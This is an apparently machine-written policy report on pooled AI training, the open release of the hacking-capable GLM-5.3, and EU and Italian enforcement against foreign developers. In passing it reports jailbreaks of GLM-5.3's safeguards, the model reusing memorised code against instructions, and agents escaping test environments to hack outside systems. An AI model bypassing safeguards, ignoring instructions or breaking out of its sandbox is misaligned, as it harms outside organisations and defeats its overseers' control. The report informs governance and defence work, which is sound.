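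Covenant-72B roughly matches the two conventional models with less compute than either. The comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Covenant-72B's MMLU score was only 62.5% before the final 14 billion tokens, so its lead on that test probably comes more from the choice of data than from how the chips were connected. The comparison is still good evidence that pooling chips did not reduce quality much at this scale.

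The conventional models were also old by then. Llama 2 dates from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, described Covenant-72B as a standard model for 2023 or 2024 and a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

### Other pooled runs, and the distance to the frontier

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, on up to 112 H100s belonging to participants it had approved. In 2025 it pooled more than 800 machines to turn QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, into INTELLECT-2 using reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. This method suits training over the internet well because most of the work is writing answers, which a machine can do on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B,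 though they are unsure whether pooling the machines was the cause.

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports using 512 H200s, linked by a fast data-centre network, for two months, starting from a base model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The resulting model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, eleven points above R1. Prime Intellect is known for pooled training, but it got its strongest model of the three from conventional hardware and another developer's base model.

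Pluralis Research has instead tried to use much weaker hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers contributed 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The software split the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine one, so no card had to hold the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The pool was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster, and the finished model closely matched a conventionally trained one. But the model had only 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, so the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what Covenant-72B took.

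Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was already in training by then, also used about a thousandth as much. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

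Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training runs will catch up with the largest centralised ones this decade, mainly because so much hardware would have to join. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and that sum would buy an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. The Bitcoin comparison seems too optimistic, because miners invest in the expectation of earning their money back, and the leading start-ups in pooled training had raised only around $145 million in total by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

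Pooled training runs are much closer to the legal compute thresholds than to the frontier. One more year of twentyfold growth from Covenant-72B would take a pooled run to about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Who counts as the developer

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Covenant AI fits this description well. Its researchers helped design the model and set the size of the training steps, which they adjusted when participation fell and again when progress stalled. They also fine-tuned the finished model and published the weights. The participants supplied chips and electricity. Even a participant who took part in every round would have contributed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

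The Commission's guidelines also cover joint projects, where the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A website that only hosts the weights does not become the provider. In principle, these rules settle who the provider is in most cases, but a fine on a consortium would have little effect if the consortium has no legal existence, bank account or address.

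Covenant-72B probably counts as a general-purpose model. Covenant AI still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but it may be exempt from several other duties because it released the model under an open-source licence. For example, a non-EU provider of such a model does not have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the European Commission may have nobody there to question. A provider loses the exemptions if it makes money from the model, such as by charging for access or essential support. Covenant AI earned cryptocurrency from the network while training the model, and the guidelines' examples do not clearly cover this case.

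The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would apply only to a much larger run than Covenant-72B's. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The word "initiated" would probably cover an organiser that owned no chips. The revenue test for the heaviest duties counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so it would not count strangers who join a pool. The organiser of a pooled frontier model might only have to publish a basic report on it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about its risks.

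All these laws depend on someone reporting how much compute a run used. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical way to check developers' figures. Covenant-72B was more open than most commercial runs in this respect, because anyone could count the participating accounts on the blockchain. But the accounts do not identify their owners and can change hands.

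A regulator could also have turned to the companies the run relied on. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, so an order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the training. Chips as powerful as B200s usually sit in data centres, whose operators have customers' names and payment records.

Bittensor may have been less decentralised than it appeared. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, said the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote the original Gauntlet paper, of making changes unilaterally and cutting off the payments that were Covenant AI's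 income. These are one side's allegations in a commercial dispute. If they are accurate, one person could withhold the money that kept a training run going, and a court could order that person to do so.

Pluralis-8B had an organiser too. A single program admitted every machine to the run, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored training and saved its progress. However, Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no single party ever holds all the weights. That would leave a regulator with nobody it could order to delete them.

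### Weighing the risks and benefits

Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, though some developers were aiming for it. They distinguish decentralised training from distributed training, in which one company spreads a run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. That company is clearly responsible for the run, but if a network had no organiser, there might be nobody to hold accountable and no obvious way to switch it off.

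They consider this a more serious problem than the release of open weights. Someone who downloads a model still needs a lot of specialised hardware to run it at scale, most of which is in data centres that a government can reach. A network of individually owned machines might in future both train a model and run it. Kryś and colleagues also expect pooled training to help spread powerful models to more people. They don't think it makes chips less important, because it changes where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer needs. Large companies can adopt the same techniques, and export controls on chips remain useful.

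Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall, and they ask governments to weigh its benefits too. Pooled training could give people an alternative to a few very powerful companies. It could also let hospitals or businesses train a shared model without handing over their private data, which might help countries cooperate while keeping their data at home.

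They recommend judging pooled training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. If pooled training stays well behind the frontier and defences keep improving, governments may not need to intervene. By this standard Covenant-72B added very little danger, because anyone who wanted a capable model in March 2026 could download a much better one. Pooled training would add more danger if companies stopped giving away strong models, because it would then be one of the few ways for people without a data centre to obtain a new base model.

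## GLM-5.3: a powerful model released from another jurisdiction

In 2026 Chinese companies were giving away very strong models. On 14 August Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and building working attacks on them. The US government had put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send the company anything covered by US export rules. The listing does not restrict Z.ai from releasing its models to others.

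### Two weeks from announcement to release

Z.ai held the weights back at first. It wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August 2026, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) both confirm. After that, access was no longer limited to those partners.

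GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) explains that all of the improvement came from further training, much of it reinforcement learning. Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and wrote on the model's page that these skills grew faster than the company expected. A developer can evidently make a model much more dangerous in two months without training a new base model.

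The licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. That covers the biggest cloud companies, but a criminal would ignore the licence. Hardware is more of an obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, which is enough only for a heavily compressed copy and still requires a server or an expensive workstation.

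### What the evaluators found

Several evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to write a program that exploits it. Scoring software then runs the program and awards up to 16 points, with full marks for a complete attack.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 earned 54.4% of the points on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. By Z.ai's own account, its model was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

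The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the model's release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw.

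On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted in April because it considered it too dangerous for general release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also reports that on 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none. These percentages are far below Z.ai's 54.4% because Z.ai's figure includes points for partial success.

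Fasano and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic chose the techniques, and it had a motive to present an unrestricted rival as dangerous because it competes with Z.ai and had already decided to restrict its own model. Still, the finding is consistent with a test by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of a series of offensive tasks.

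The best check on the capability figures comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body that sells no models. On 2 October it reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. On 30 October it published very different results for GLM-5.3, detailed in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points on ExploitBench, against 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It reached the highest level of attack on eight of the 41 flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole set cost about $679 to run.

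Irregular tested longer attacks using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to plan a sequence of dependent steps through a simulated network and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten somewhat different scenarios. GLM-5.3 therefore seems much closer to the leading models on tasks involving a single flaw than on complete attacks.

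### What the tests may miss

The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite conclusion, because GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points in its first run, well below its predecessor. The logs showed that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mainly affecting how the testing software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. It could not tell which change mattered most. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and people who download the weights can keep changing the set-up, or the model itself, until it works.

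Other features of the tests make the model look more dangerous than it is. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model could take over someone's computer. The flaws are also public, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them or fixes for them. Irregular found direct evidence of this problem in a different test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

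Remembering earlier code helps a model less with software that was never public. But much of the world's important software is open source, and an attacker doesn't care whether a model found a flaw by reasoning or by memory. GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a popular browser over a day, with less than an hour of attention from one Anthropic researcher.

### How far open models trail closed ones

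Capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and then in an open-weight one. To measure it, evaluators give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for specialists with over ten years of security experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The other is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs, and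 AISI counts how many steps it completes. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated network. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two organizations used different tests, so they don't necessarily disagree about what the model can do.

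| Evaluator, 2026 | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

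In July AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By 8 December it had an answer in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports a test of a model that Moonshot released in October, with open weights from November. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about four months, or five counting from the release of the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the ability of freely available models had risen.

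The December result depends on few successes. On a small simulated company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 did not complete, and that neither managed the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi as released, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had antivirus software but no human defenders, and AISI cautions that the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

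The lag also differs between companies and between skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, a strong general model, scored 32.2% in a cyber assessment in July, when leading American models averaged 76.2%. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the company may have distilled Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming but not on hacking. If so, general benchmarks are a poor guide to how soon a particular dangerous skill will spread.

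Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Two new OpenAI models have already completed the network that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match them in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. Many defenders have less time than the full lag because developers initially release their most capable closed models only to vetted users.

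### What Chinese law required of Z.ai

China was the one country whose government could readily have stopped the release. Its main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm, and officials pay particular attention to politically forbidden content. The measures cover a chatbot that Z.ai runs in China, but publishing model weights is not obviously a service, and the measures set no limit on the hacking ability of published models.

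China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid people to distribute tools designed specifically for attacks, or to give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreigner other than the product's maker. Neither ban clearly covers a general-purpose model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws. The rules therefore place clearer limits on a Chinese researcher who has found one flaw than on a company that publishes a model capable of finding thousands.

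Chinese authorities had good reason to know what GLM-5.3 could do. Since the release of GLM-5.2, Z.ai and more than ten outside security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 flaws of medium or high severity. 吕 reports that they were submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases. An arm of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, runs one of those databases.

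Z.ai said the model's advanced cyber skills called for two extra weeks of assessment, and did not mention a regulator in the explanation quoted by IT之家. Officials may have had a say in private. But if Z.ai made the decision alone, the only check on the release was the company's judgement of its own product. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters afterwards that China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing.

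### What other governments could do

In June the US government had shown how quickly it could act against a domestic company. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls three days later to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Martin describes the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

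The order worked because Anthropic was an American company that still had sole control of the weights. GLM-5.3 came from a Chinese developer that had already released its weights. The United States could have ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to take the file down, but hosts in China could have kept offering it. A ban on using the model would have been easier to enforce against businesses than against criminals, so it would have taken a cheap tool away from many defenders while doing little to stop attackers. Zhou reported that the US government was not banning Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. Its newer measures concern the chips and American model outputs that help Chinese developers build their next models.

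Foreign governments could at least test a model and warn others about it, but the timing matters. CAISI and AISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights. An assessment at that stage can still influence the developer, or at least give defenders some notice. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the weights became public. An institute can test a model before its weights are public only if the developer offers some form of access, as Moonshot did by selling Kimi K3 through its own service, and even then it cannot make a foreign company wait for the results.

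Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. But in October the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. A July column in Lawfare had already called keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus less on export bans and more on securing computer systems. The column is right about models that are already public, since better defence is almost the only option left, but it underrates delay, which gives defenders more time to fix flaws.

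Security teams cannot fix every flaw at once, so they rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them. Japan's institute proposed also considering whether a freely available model has exploited the flaw in a test. It has not yet checked whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns companies not to delay a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

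### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a company-controlled service can't fully match. AISI lists several, though it also calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A hospital or government department can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work and pay only for the computing. The developer can't later change the model or take it away, whereas foreign customers who relied on Anthropic's best models lost them under the June order, which came from a government they had no say in.

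Researchers benefit too. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires direct access to a model's weights. Outsiders can also test the exact model that other people are using, as Irregular did with the official release of GLM-5.3, and can repeat the test years later.

Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in their own software, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge despite criticizing the release. This may matter most to small companies and volunteer programmers, who are less likely to be approved to use a restricted model. Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. The model is better at finding flaws than exploiting them, which helps defenders because they mainly need to find a flaw in order to fix it, while an attacker must also exploit it.

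Competition is another benefit. In early August 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by about 80%, and Google and Anthropic released cheaper options. 吕 attributes the cuts mainly to pressure from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Chinese developers were raising their own prices at the same time, and DeepSeek's peak rate for output from V4-Pro went from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. But any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model for less than the developer charges, if the licence allows it.

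Most of these benefits would remain if developers published general-purpose models but withheld the most dangerous skills. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 extra training in finding software flaws. It could have published a version without that training and offered the trained version only to vetted users. Someone with enough chips and expertise could still add the training back, and the published model's ordinary programming skill would still help it hack to some extent. But they would have to do that work themselves, which would give defenders more time.

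## Italy, the EU and DeepSeek: claiming authority over a foreign developer

Foreign governments could do little about GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. They have more options when a developer also runs a service, because they can regulate what it offers their residents. DeepSeek was an early test of this authority. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also had a free chatbot, available on a website and in an app that millions of people downloaded within days. The chatbot collected personal data, and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to many companies outside the EU.

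### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. According to Garante Privacy's *IA*, the regulator asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the consumer group Altroconsumo had complained about the chatbot and that the companies had 20 days to answer.

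DeepSeek told the Garante the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante checked, and its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* confirms that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked for people with an account, and new users could try to register, although DeepSeek was limiting registrations because of a cyberattack.

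The Garante concluded from this that it had jurisdiction, because Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people inside it, even if the company charges nothing and has no office there. The Garante then found several breaches. DeepSeek had not properly answered the Garante's questions. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. It kept the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

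On 30 January, two days after its first letter, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also opened an investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), but there is no sign so far that the investigation has led to a fine. Disobeying such an order can be a crime in Italy and can also bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

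The order does not seem to have stopped Italians from using the website. On 10 December 2025, officials at a different Italian authority asked the chatbot in Italian how it was and recorded its reply. DeepSeek can hardly offer a chatbot to people in Italy without processing their data.

The order did not cover R1's weights, which anyone could download and modify, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out. The Garante had little reason to restrict them, because running R1 on your own computer sends no data to DeepSeek and is therefore safer for privacy. But if an authority worried about what a model can do issued the same kind of order, it would remove the hosted version, whose operator can filter requests and close accounts, and leave the downloadable version, which nobody supervises.

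The Garante had done better with OpenAI, after making a similar order against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, changed its privacy information and age checks, and reopened the service about four weeks later. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 while the case continued (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary and many paying customers in Europe, so it had good reason to deal with the Garante even when it disagreed.

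### What DeepSeek agreed to, and what it refused

The officials who chatted with DeepSeek in December worked for Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law. The AGCM had opened a case in April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate.

This time DeepSeek took part, asking to see the case file, attending a hearing in September and offering commitments, which the AGCM made binding on 16 December (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and on the registration page, translate its terms into Italian, and work on reducing hallucinations. If it breaks these promises, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches can suspend its business for up to 30 days. The AGCM closed the case without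 finding an infringement, and reported in April 2026 that the warnings were in place (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*).

DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China and that its chat page had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. The second statement is hard to reconcile with its claim to the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market. The AGCM's demands were probably easier to accept than the Garante's. A banner and a translation cost very little, whereas the Garante objected to where DeepSeek keeps its users' data and who in China can see it.

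On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither. Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, as Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

Instead, Kamp turned to companies that have a base in the EU. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (BlnBDI, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). A store that receives such a notice must review the app and make a decision, but it doesn't have to remove the app. Both companies refused to block it. Kamp's office said it would file a complaint with the stores and might then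 go to an out-of-court dispute body (BlnBDI, *Jahresbericht 2025*).

### How the AI Act covers foreign developers

Privacy law gave these authorities power over the chatbot and its users' data. The EU AI Act covers the model itself, and Article 2(1)(a) extends it to foreign providers. A developer that gives its model away is still a provider, because the definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge" (Springlex, *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Act's recitals count direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. However, the supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a student who posts weights as a hobby may fall outside the Act.

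| Article | Duty or power | How it works for a foreign developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Open-source models are exempt from the documentation, unless they carry systemic risk |
| 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU | Same exemption |
| 55 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No exemption for open-source models |
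| 91 and 92 | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model | The Commission can download the weights and test them without the developer's help |
| 93 | The Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The developer can take down its own copy, but not other people's |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the provider | The Commission needs the developer to have money or property within its reach |

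The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When turnover is below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could ruin a small company with customers in Europe.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in writing before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to resign and inform the Office if it thinks the provider is breaking the law. Friedl (2025) traces the idea to earlier EU laws on privacy, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices. Appointing a representative gives officials an address and someone who has to reply, but it does not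 give the Commission any assets to seize, because fines under Article 101 fall on the provider.

DeepSeek may not need a representative for R1, because the model has an open licence and was well below the compute threshold for systemic risk. But DeepSeek sells access to its models, which could disqualify it from the open-source exemption. It does not have to settle this yet, because Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out later and have no grace period. If either carries systemic risk, its developer has to meet all the duties in the table.

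The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation mainly postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it did not roll back anything already in force. Article 2(1)(a) still covers providers outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models therefore still apply as of the end of 2026.

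The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Under the AI Act, the AI Office would now normally supervise DeepSeek's chatbot, rather than 27 national governments. National supervision had started slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about it, according to 高雅's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

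### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received one. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The Office aimed the second set especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with it or had not published a summary of their training data.

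According to 张颖 (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, the Commission said the recipients of its letters came from different regions but did not publish the list. The press has named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Chinese developers may well have received letters too, but the Commission has not said so. Outsiders cannot easily check who has appointed a representative, because a provider only has to show the mandate to the AI Office on request.

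In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first list of signatories, published that August, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A provider of a model with systemic risk that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying (*Article 55, EU AI Act*).

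The Act's reach is uncertain even when companies cooperate. The safety questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. 张颖 attributes the disagreement to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's model was still in internal testing.

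In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office has few people to act on such threats. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it makes sense for the office to begin with companies that reply to its letters.

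### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

The AI Act's model rules are too new to show what happens when a foreign company refuses to pay a fine, but privacy law has a well-known case. Five European authorities fined Clearview AI, a New York company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the web without permission and built a search engine that police use to identify people.

| Authority | Year | Fine |
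|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. The company says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. The European authorities relied on Article 3(2)(b), which covers companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there.

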